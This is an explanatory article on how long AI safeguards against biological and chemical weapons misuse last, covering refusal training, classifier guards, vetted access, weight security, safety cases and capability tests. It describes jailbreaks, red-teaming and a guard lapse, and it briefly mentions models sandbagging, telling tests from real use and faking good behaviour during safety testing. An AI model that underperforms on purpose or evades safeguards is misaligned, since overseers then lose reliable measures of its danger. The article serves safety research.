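# Durability of AI model safeguards against misuse for weapons development

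## Capability limits and deliberate safeguards

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can explain laboratory methods, plan experiments and spot mistakes in them. Somebody trying to make a biological or chemical weapon could use the same help. Two kinds of protection reduce this risk. A *capability limit* is a task that a model cannot do well enough to help with a weapon, however it is prompted. A *deliberate safeguard* is a measure that a developer adds to stop misuse. The durability of either is how long it lasts and what it can withstand.

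A model that lacks the ability to help with weapons development cannot provide that help, however persuasive the user's request. If a model has the ability, preventing misuse depends on how well its safeguards work, who can bypass them and whether staff keep them in place. A capability limit needs no protection, but it may not last, because developers train each new model to be better at science in general, and the ability to help with weapons development can emerge as a result, even if no one intended it.

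Developers rely on both limited capabilities and deliberate safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that in February 2026 the company kept its weaker models under lighter safeguards because it believed their limited capabilities kept catastrophic risk low. Its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had heavier safeguards. Other companies have also had to stop relying on limited capabilities alone. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

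When a model gives a bad answer to a dangerous question, testers cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or was trained to hold back. To measure capability, they therefore use a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training, and try to draw out its full ability, a process called *elicitation*.

### Safeguards in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, separates safeguards that change the weights from safeguards in the service around the model.

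Refusal training changes the model's weights, and every member of the group includes it in its safety framework. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, including replies that decline to give weapons instructions. They then have people compare replies and use reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, to strengthen this behaviour. Some developers have another AI system compare the replies instead, guided by written principles. This training changes the model's behaviour but not its underlying ability. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets past the safeguards, can still elicit that ability, and further training can remove the refusals altogether.

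Developers can filter training data, using keyword lists or automated classifiers to remove hazardous documents before the model trains on them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Deciding what to remove is hard because vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge about pathogens, and because a model may infer something hazardous from documents that each look harmless.

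Unlearning is an attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. One approach trains the model further on data that overwrites the hazardous knowledge, and another alters how the model stores that knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to reverse unlearning with fairly modest effort, and that a model may reconstruct the lost knowledge from related knowledge it kept.

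Filtering and unlearning are deliberate safeguards that work by limiting a model's capabilities, so the two categories overlap. The Forum classifies both methods as "capability limitation". Where they succeed, the model lacks the capability, so a user gains nothing by persuading it not to refuse. But the limit exists only if the developer chooses to impose it on each new model, and it may make each one less useful to honest scientists. Training a model on plausible but false instructions is a more experimental method of the same type, but it could mislead those scientists too.

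### Safeguards around the model

The remaining safeguards are part of the service through which people reach the model. A *classifier guard* is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited content in real time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one. Staff write a set of rules, which they call a constitution, to distinguish allowed content from prohibited content. They develop training data from the rules, train the guard on it, and check the result. The guard still blocks some harmless requests (false positives) and misses some harmful ones (false negatives).

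Much of biology is *dual-use*, meaning that the same work can serve good or harmful ends, so it is hard to separate legitimate requests from dangerous ones. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it chose a wide safety margin and blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August 2026 cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's own testing, but the safeguards still applied to virology, toxicology and molecular design.

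When the system blocks a request to Fable 5, it passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to somebody with bad intentions. This safeguard therefore depends partly on a capability limit, and it is only as reliable as the judgement that Opus 5, with its own protections, cannot help very much.

Account checks restrict who can use a model. A developer may ask for proof of identity, refuse users in countries under sanctions, or open a new model to a small group first. *Vetted access* lets approved users do more with a model than the public can. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable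 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November 2026.

Vetting can cover many people. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifier guards, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. These figures exclude a separate product for US officials with security clearances. Since November 2025 Anthropic has exempted individuals within large organisations instead of the whole organisation.

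Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations that no single message would show, so that staff can act against an account or repair a weakness. It often comes too late to block a particular answer, but it can use slower and more thorough classifiers because no user is waiting. Its record is mixed. Anthropic had planned to search past traffic for signs of jailbreaks, but by February it had given that work lower priority because the results were not actionable enough. However, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven areas in which the company's investigators disrupted activity between December 2025 and August 2026.

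An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A downloaded copy includes only the safeguards in the weights, which are the model's refusals and any gaps that filtering or unlearning left in its knowledge. It doesn't include the classifier guards, account checks and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. A stolen copy would lack these too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so a thief who took them would have the model without the guards that make Fable fit for the public. For this reason Anthropic counts the security of the weights among its protections. In February it judged that most attackers would find the weights difficult to steal, but it made an exception for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers.

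### Which weapons, and in whose hands

Most public work on weapons misuse concerns biology and chemistry. Anthropic's stated reason for this focus is that knowledge can greatly speed up the making of biological and chemical weapons, whereas nuclear and radiological weapons are limited more by access to materials. It works on nuclear risks separately with the US Department of Energy. Between biology and chemistry, it gives priority to biological agents with pandemic potential, arguing that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to notice. The evidence is therefore most extensive for biology, and results there may not apply to other weapons.

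Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, distinguishes between helping a novice acquire a known weapon and helping an expert team develop a new one. The first threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. The second, CB-2, covers models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top universities develop, from start to finish, a weapon that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

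In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company therefore relies on deliberate safeguards to prevent misuse by novices, because it can no longer count on the model's limited capabilities to do so. It still relies partly on those limits to prevent misuse by expert teams.

How much Anthropic can rely on its models' limited capabilities depends on the wording of the threshold. It used to set CB-2 at models that could "significantly help" such a team, but during 2026 it changed this to models that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news article about the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reports the company's position that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors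 but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the greater danger, but Anthropic would have had a harder time maintaining under the old wording that the capability limit still held.

Not all real users fit these two types. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but still lack enough practical laboratory skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. Insiders can get past identity and authorisation checks. States gain relatively less because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement may matter more when they can combine it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

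### Uplift, thresholds and red-teaming

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. In a trial that Anthropic reported, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. The uplift from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.7 times. Every plan still contained critical failures, so a high ratio does not mean that anyone could have completed the project.

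Measured uplift depends as much on the choice of comparison as on the model. If the control group may use last year's chatbots, measured uplift can stay small from one release to the next while everyone's absolute ability rises. Anthropic suggests one way around this in its definition of CB-2, which uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison.

*Threshold* has two meanings in this field. A capability threshold, such as CB-1, describes a dangerous ability in words and ties it to the protections that a developer plans to apply. A *rule-out threshold* is a test score below which a developer concludes that a model lacks the ability. In the planning trial, Anthropic had set the rule-out threshold at an uplift of 2.8 times, and Opus 4 scored below it. The company still applied the stronger protections because, given all its test results, it was no longer comfortable ruling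 out the need for them.

This caution had some basis, because estimating real-world danger from a test score requires judgement. Anthropic admits that it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, and that its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Experts also disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that turns theory into working results. Developers who argue that a model is safe because it scored low on such tests are making an *inability argument*. This is a type of *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

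*Red-teaming* means making authorised attempts to cause a system to fail, to measure and repair its weaknesses. Anthropic runs a standing red-teaming programme and pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new *universal jailbreak*, a single bypass that works across most prohibited questions in a domain. An average of more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026.

### Four meanings of "durable"

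Protections can last as models improve, but capability limits are the most vulnerable because progress weakens them even if no one attacks them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous ability could go undetected before release because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. For deliberate safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum points out that capable models become cheaper to train, and that one company's careful safeguards may become obsolete once another developer offers a similar model without any.

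A protection can also last while people keep looking for ways past it. Refusal training and classifier guards face such attempts every day. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repair a guard after each discovery, so the guard's durability depends on how fast attackers find jailbreaks and how fast the developer fixes them. Anthropic expects to keep its protections against novices strong enough, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

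*Tamper resistance* is the degree to which a safeguard survives when someone deliberately retrains a model or edits its weights. It matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall the copies. Filtering the training data is not a complete solution, since researchers restored a modest part of the capability that Evo 2's developers had excluded this way.

Finally, safeguards must withstand ordinary operating errors, even without an attacker. Anthropic first deployed models with biological classifier guards in May 2025. The Next Web reported that, until April 2026, those guards did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The company later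 searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it now considers it more likely that it has similar undiscovered faults.

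## Arguments for and against relying on what a model cannot do

Before releasing a model, a developer can argue that it lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards keep the ability from people who would misuse it. Either argument can take the form of a safety case, which engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries already write. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) report that most practitioners consider the method effective, but that little empirical evidence supports this view and some critics think the method gives false assurance. A written argument does at least let outsiders see which step they disagree with.

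Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, illustrate ways to argue that a model is safe with the example of a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe wherever it lies. If the robber is an adult in jail, the diamond is safe as long as the jail holds. A free adult might also leave the diamond alone out of respect for the law. An inability argument treats the model as the infant. Among safeguards against misuse, a classifier guard works like the jail, and refusal training is meant to make the model like the adult who respects the law.

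*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups refusal training with a real lack of ability, as "intrinsic" limits on what a model does, although a jailbreak can defeat only the refusals. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, treated the two separately. It allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

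### The inability argument, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through an inability argument in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template concerns cyberattacks, not biological or chemical weapons, but its structure closely follows the general scheme of Clymer and colleagues, who use bioweapons as one example.

To specify the harm, Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break that claim into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, someone with general technical skills but no security training finds and exploits software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can list every scenario, so they concentrate on the easiest. If the model cannot help with those, it very probably cannot help with harder ones. This works only if the developer knows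 which scenarios are easiest, and it may not, because governments keep some attack methods secret.

Next, the developer works out which capabilities each scenario requires and chooses *proxy tasks*, safe exercises that stand in for the dangerous work. In cybersecurity, these can be puzzles in which the model must break into a test system and find a hidden string of text. For bioweapons, Clymer and colleagues give the example of a set of questions about weapons development. A model that fails a good proxy task should also be unable to do the dangerous work, but a model that passes may still be harmless. Easy tests can therefore be very informative about weak models but not about strong ones.

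To set the score for the rule-out threshold, testers need to know how well people at each skill level perform without the model. In the cyber template, the model must not raise a technical non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. Goemans and colleagues recommend measuring unaided performance with experiments, but warn that volunteers may lack a real attacker's determination and face different practical constraints.

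The next step is elicitation, in which testers try better prompts, give the model tools, and build *scaffolding*, software that lets it plan and carry out a task over many steps. They also *fine-tune* it, or train it further on examples of the task. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues considered fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best available method, because a model that still fails after extensive practice on worked examples probably lacks the ability. How hard testers should try depends on the attacker they have in mind, since a state, for example, may have better training data than they do.

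Finally, the developer adds a safety margin, which it can measure by testing how far the model gets on easier versions of the task. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training using over 10% of the computing power used in the original training. Once actual improvements use up that allowance, the safety case no longer applies and the developer has to write a new one.

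All these steps have to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-component fragment of the cyber template and calculated that a developer would need 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence in each component gives only about 70% overall. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, so several separate lines of evidence for the same claim would lower the requirement.

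### Turning red-teaming into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where the inability argument fails. Its hypothetical developer has found that the helpful-only model would give meaningful help to novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer therefore has to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen level.

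Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer records how long each person spends and how many requests succeed. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the helpful-only model's answer). Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer tests them separately and adds the time a banned user would lose. The result is a curve that relates effort to prohibited help obtained.

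The developer then puts this curve into an *uplift model*, a calculation of how much the AI system adds to existing risk. For any situation, the yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer estimates *R* for a world without the AI system and for a world with the protected system, and subtracts the first figure from the second.

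The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker needs 30 days with the helpful-only model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 20 days. The attacker then needs 50 days with the protected model, and some people will give up before then. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how long attackers are willing to keep trying, since a three-week delay would stop many people who would quit after a month but barely hinder those prepared to work for years.

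Conditions change after release, so the developer keeps paying red-teamers to look for weaknesses and commits to correcting any dangerous rise in risk within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. In their example, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. They describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and the one-month limit as arbitrary. The simulation illustrates how a developer could reason about response times, not how much time a real developer would have.

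### Advantages of a missing capability

A developer who can establish inability need not predict which jailbreaks people will invent, or how many people will look for them.

A capability limit can also prevent misuse after a model is stolen. Under the definition used by Clymer and colleagues, an inability argument must hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction, whereas arguments based on control measures require secure weights. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman of ailabwatch doubted several companies' claims about the security of their weights. A thief could train a stolen model further, so the limit holds only if the developer's elicitation and safety margin accounted for such training.

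Operating errors also matter less when the model itself lacks dangerous abilities. The Next Web reported an eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's classifier guards, which would have been harmless if the models behind them could not have helped with a weapon. This protection does not depend on working software, staff who watch for abuse or a budget for repairs.

Relying on what a model cannot do also avoids wrongly refusing legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, though they still get no help with tasks beyond the model's ability. This advantage applies mainly to limits that nobody imposed, rather than to gaps that a developer creates by filtering training data or unlearning.

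Inability arguments also have a practical advantage, because capability is easier to measure than risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. The uplift model requires estimates of how many attackers there are, how patient they are and how much damage they would do. A developer who can show that an AI model adds nothing useful doesn't need those estimates. This is a good reason to use inability arguments for as long as they hold.

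### Objections to relying on capability limits

Safety arguments based on what a model cannot do stop applying once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rated arguments from dangerous capability tests "strong" for the confidence they can provide but "weak" for how well they would apply to more powerful systems. They reasoned that an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous capabilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a safety case framework for AI systems that manipulate people, contains the same expectation about manipulation.

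Progress outside AI can also make a model's limitations less protective. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, notes that the parts of an attack that do not involve AI may get easier. Suppose a model can help with most of a project but not with one difficult laboratory step, and a company starts selling equipment that makes this step routine. The model would become more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights, and retesting it would produce the same scores. To recognize the change, the developer would have to reconsider the scenario on which the tests depend.

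As training gets cheaper, one company's safeguards can become obsolete, and so can limits on what its model can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests responses that include controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could still stop an attacker after the relevant knowledge had spread.

Developers cannot tell exactly when a model gains a dangerous capability it used to lack. In a post about version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Larger studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available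 by the time the studies finished.

The usual reply is that developers can act before a model reaches the threshold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its plans for advanced AI, describe safety buffers measured in computing power or in months. When a model scores within the buffer, the developer begins preparing safeguards. This depends on capability rising fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and effort, which Shah and colleagues assume. They make no assumption about how fast it rises over time, because AI may speed up AI research. A six-month buffer could therefore cover much more progress one year than the year before, so a buffer measured in computing power seems safer.

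Inability is also harder to demonstrate than ability. One successful run proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers used poor methods. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is always another way to improve a model's performance, so testers cannot clearly tell when they have done enough. A more advanced model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform in a test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests at that time could not generally rule out a harmful capability.

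A developer under commercial pressure to release a model has a reason to test it on tasks it does badly. Stein-Perlman argued that companies had claimed their earlier models lacked dangerous biological capabilities without showing it. Goemans and colleagues suggest independent review of the tasks and thresholds, and setting the thresholds low enough that a moderate amount of hidden ability would not matter. Low thresholds will sometimes lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, but that mistake is easier to correct than failing to restrict a dangerous one.

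A developer may also discover after release that it underestimated a model. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. If users discover something similar for weapons-related work, a model that passed its tests could become dangerous without anyone changing its weights. The developer can watch for new techniques, retest the model and withdraw it if necessary, but only if it still controls every copy. This weakens the claim that capability limits survive theft, because they do so only while the original judgement is correct, and nobody can recall the stolen copies if it turns out to be wrong. For the same reason, Goemans and colleagues say that the safety case for an open-weight model may need to cover developments further into the future.

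The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* recommends placing less confidence in an inability argument as test scores approach the threshold, and adding other kinds of argument for more capable systems. This seems the strongest of the replies, because the developer does not have to identify exactly when the model becomes capable. The developer adds safeguards while the model probably still lacks the capability, and loses relatively little if they were unnecessary.

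### Objections to relying on safeguards

A red team has weeks or months to test a model's safeguards before release. Afterwards, a much larger group can look for weaknesses, and somebody with no interest in weapons may publish a jailbreak that a would-be attacker then uses. Shah and colleagues compensate by giving red-teamers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version to attack. Clymer and colleagues would hire people more skilled than the novices they represent, pay them well for success, and let them search for jailbreaks online as an attacker could. These measures make developers less likely to underestimate how easily the safeguards can be defeated, but they cannot show that the red team has found every weakness.

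Each failure also matters more as the model becomes more capable, because jailbreaking a weak model yields only weak advice. Bypassing safeguards used to make some models' answers worse, but according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), recent research indicates that this loss disappears as models become more capable. A safeguard that fails at a constant rate will therefore permit more harm over time, and it must improve just to keep risk constant.

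The safeguards argument does not fit some threats. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can cause harm within days, a developer who takes a month to respond will be too late. A representative set of requests is also hard to write for a domain with many routes to harm. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Their approach is better suited to projects that take a novice months and require repeated help. Many people expect an attempt to make a biological weapon to follow this pattern.

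One clear advantage of safeguards on a hosted model is that the developer can often see when they fail and repair them. By contrast, an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability may be wrong for a year without producing any incident or complaint. Safeguards lose this advantage if attackers keep a jailbreak secret.

Even when a developer argues that a model is safe because of its safeguards, the AI Security Institute expects the argument will usually rely on some claims about what the model cannot do. For example, it says the developer must show that the model itself is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, because safeguards against human users may not stop a model that tries to undermine them.

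The 2025 safety case relies on several claims about what the model cannot do. Clymer and colleagues assume that the system can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one specified route, which implies that it cannot give dangerous help to experts or to anyone along another route. They also assume that it cannot cause large-scale harm by itself and cannot reliably fake good behaviour throughout safety testing. Even the central estimate depends on capability tests, because the developer must know how much the helpful-only model would improve an attacker's chances. Poor elicitation would make that figure too low, and the developer would then accept safeguards that were too weak.

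### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation much simpler than the uplift model shows how the two kinds of protection trade off. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and *u* the amount by which access to the model raises the attacker's chance of success. The added risk per attempt is *q* × *u*. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | *u* | *q* | Added risk per attempt |
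|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak model, no safeguards | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Stronger model, no safeguards | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Stronger model, good safeguards | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Stronger model, safeguards half as good | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Model wrongly judged weak, no safeguards | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Model wrongly judged weak, good safeguards | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |

The weak model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk with no protection. When *u* rises to 5%, the developer needs safeguards that stop 98% of attackers to bring the added risk back to 0.1 points. If a thief takes the weights or a software error disables the safeguards, the stronger model's added risk rises to 5 points, while the weak model's stays at 0.1.

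In the last two rows, the developer believed that *u* was 0.1% when it was really 1%. Without safeguards, the risk is ten times what the developer thought. With good safeguards already in place, the risk is 0.02%, well below the level the developer had been willing to accept. This difference is the reason for adding safeguards early, though it holds only if the same mistake does not also undermine the safeguards.

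The formula covers a single attempt, so it does not include the number of attempts or the damage from a success, and both may change if a model makes weapons work look easier. It treats access as all or nothing, although a partial answer may be enough for a skilled person. It also omits the time attackers lose and the chance that monitoring leads to their arrest.

Treating *q* as a fixed number is especially misleading. If each independent try had a 2% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A universal jailbreak would be worse, because once it spread, *q* could rise to nearly 100% for everyone. In addition, *q* and *u* may be connected. The people most able to get past safeguards could be skilled enough to need little help, which would reduce the risk, or they could be capable programmers who lack the biological knowledge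 the model offers.

Like any measure of uplift, *u* also depends on what the model is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a relative version of the inability argument. It classifies the model's biological weapons risk as limited because Beam adds an "immaterial" amount to what existing open-weight models already provide. Unlike an ordinary inability argument, this one becomes easier to make as open-weight models grow more dangerous, and a series of developers could each add an immaterial amount while the total risk kept rising. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both absolute risk and the risk added to what other models already pose. The blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed that choice in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A developer who reports only the added risk may be right that withholding one model would change little, but leaves open whether the overall risk is acceptable.

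## What capability tests show

Inability arguments and estimates of how much harm a failed safeguard would allow are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Testers measure a model's ability in biology in three main ways. They ask it questions, give it software tools and a task to finish, or have experts work with it for a fixed time and then grade what the experts produce. The last method is the most expensive. Chemistry gets less attention. The automated weapons tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 all concern biology, and its evidence on chemistry comes from experts who rated the model's help.

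### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice virology questions with images. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic considers a model's score notable if it reaches 22.1%, the average for human experts. The table gives the scores of six Claude models from 2026, in order of release. It has two score columns because Anthropic updated the test software so that newer models could use their reasoning settings.

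| Model | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 50% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

All six models scored more than twice the experts' average, but none reached 60%. Scores barely changed between Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5.1 in September. The software update raised Mythos 5's score by three points and lowered Opus 5's by four, which reversed their order. Small gaps between models on this test are therefore weak evidence that one is more capable than another.

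Ability in biology may still be growing even when scores here are level. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a 24-hour exercise in designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common step in drug research. Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 85.1%. Fable, the public version of the model, rose from 52.6% to 74.6% on a test of scientific research with software tools between the same two releases, which were about ten weeks apart.

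Multiple-choice questions also don't test most of what a weapons project would require, such as planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes.

### Agentic tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as *agents*, meaning that they could act as well as answer, for example by running code. The three tasks concern the design of DNA sequences, the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and the programming of a laboratory robot. Software checks the finished work, so the scores do not depend on a grader's opinion.

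For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had a PhD or equivalent experience and could program. They worked without AI, had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each task they finished. They spent 175 hours in total, and their average scores were 33% on DNA design, 22% on screening and 20% on programming the robot. The models did better than the median expert on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in all ten of its DNA design runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each did the same on programming the robot. The models were weakest on screening, which has no published method to follow.

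The experts' low scores make the models look somewhat better than they are, because some of the experts' mistakes were in programming, which a real laboratory could give to a programmer. Refusals also complicate the comparison. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the screening task every time, even though the prompt concealed its purpose, and Claude Opus 4 refused it in over 90% of cases. Liu and colleagues corrected the scores for refusals, but could not do so for models that never answered. On that task, the claim that every model beat the experts can therefore apply only to the models that answered.

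Liu and colleagues also checked whether success on a computer carried over to a laboratory. They had o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model among the strongest at the time, program a robot to perform a routine procedure on harmless DNA. A human assistant showed the model how the equipment was laid out, ran its code, and passed back any error messages until the code worked. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. Liu and colleagues suspect the model did worse in simulation because it did not always check its own work there. The simulated test understated what the model could do with ordinary help.

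Anthropic uses two longer exercises, built with SecureBio and two consultancies, in which a model plans a complex virology project from start to finish. Graders score the work from 0 to 1 using a rubric, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. A developer arguing that its model lacks a dangerous capability could use 0.80 as the threshold for ruling that capability out. On the first exercise, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 both scored 0.81, Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77. On the second, Mythos 5 scored 0.91 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.87.

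The 0.77 is an example of how a threshold can mislead. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in June 2026, yet it fell below a threshold that two earlier models had crossed. Anthropic found that the model wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earn points on the rubric, and did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability. A developer that applied the threshold mechanically would have taken this result as evidence that its strongest model was safe.

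Anthropic also runs the screening task from *ABC-Bench*, the only automated test for known weapons on which its models still score low. Mythos 5 succeeded for two of ten targets and Mythos 5.1 for one, while even the "low concern" level requires success for all ten. These results offer little reassurance, because the scoring can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not function. Anthropic plans to stop using the test for that reason. Between June and September, it also changed the threshold for "high concern" from beating every screening method for at least one target to doing so for all ten.

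Two other automated tests, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, measure skills a team would need to design something new. In one, the model receives genetic sequences with a measured score for each. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. The data are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

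Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its average score beat three quarters of the human participants at design and 90% of them at prediction, and in one attempt it predicted better than the best human. Anthropic treats this kind of result as an early warning because many dangerous projects require sequence design, though it is far from sufficient for any of them.

### Saturation

A test is *saturated* when models do so well that passing it no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones from the rest. Models still score below the maximum on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it can show whether one generation does better than the last. However, every recent model passes its threshold, so the threshold cannot be used to rule out dangerous capabilities.

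Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model could help with a weapon, and it has a test that 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 5%, so failing is strong evidence that the model is harmless. A few years later, models have improved, and 99% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones pass the same test. If the developer again starts with an estimate of 50% for a new model, a pass raises that estimate only to about 51%.

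Harder tests postpone the problem, but writing them, finding experts to set a baseline and checking the scoring takes time, and the models may have improved again by then. In 2025, Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Opus 4 included virology, general knowledge questions, creative problems and short computational tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test for known weapons, and it plans to retire one of them.

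Anthropic has also reversed its starting assumption. By June 2026, it treated a strong new model as CB-1 by default and would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise. Its automated scores lent "some support" to that decision but did not settle it. In September it called automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging its most capable models, because short, carefully prepared tasks may miss a general improvement that makes all biological research more productive. It now relies more on people who have worked with the model.

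### Timed exercises with expert teams

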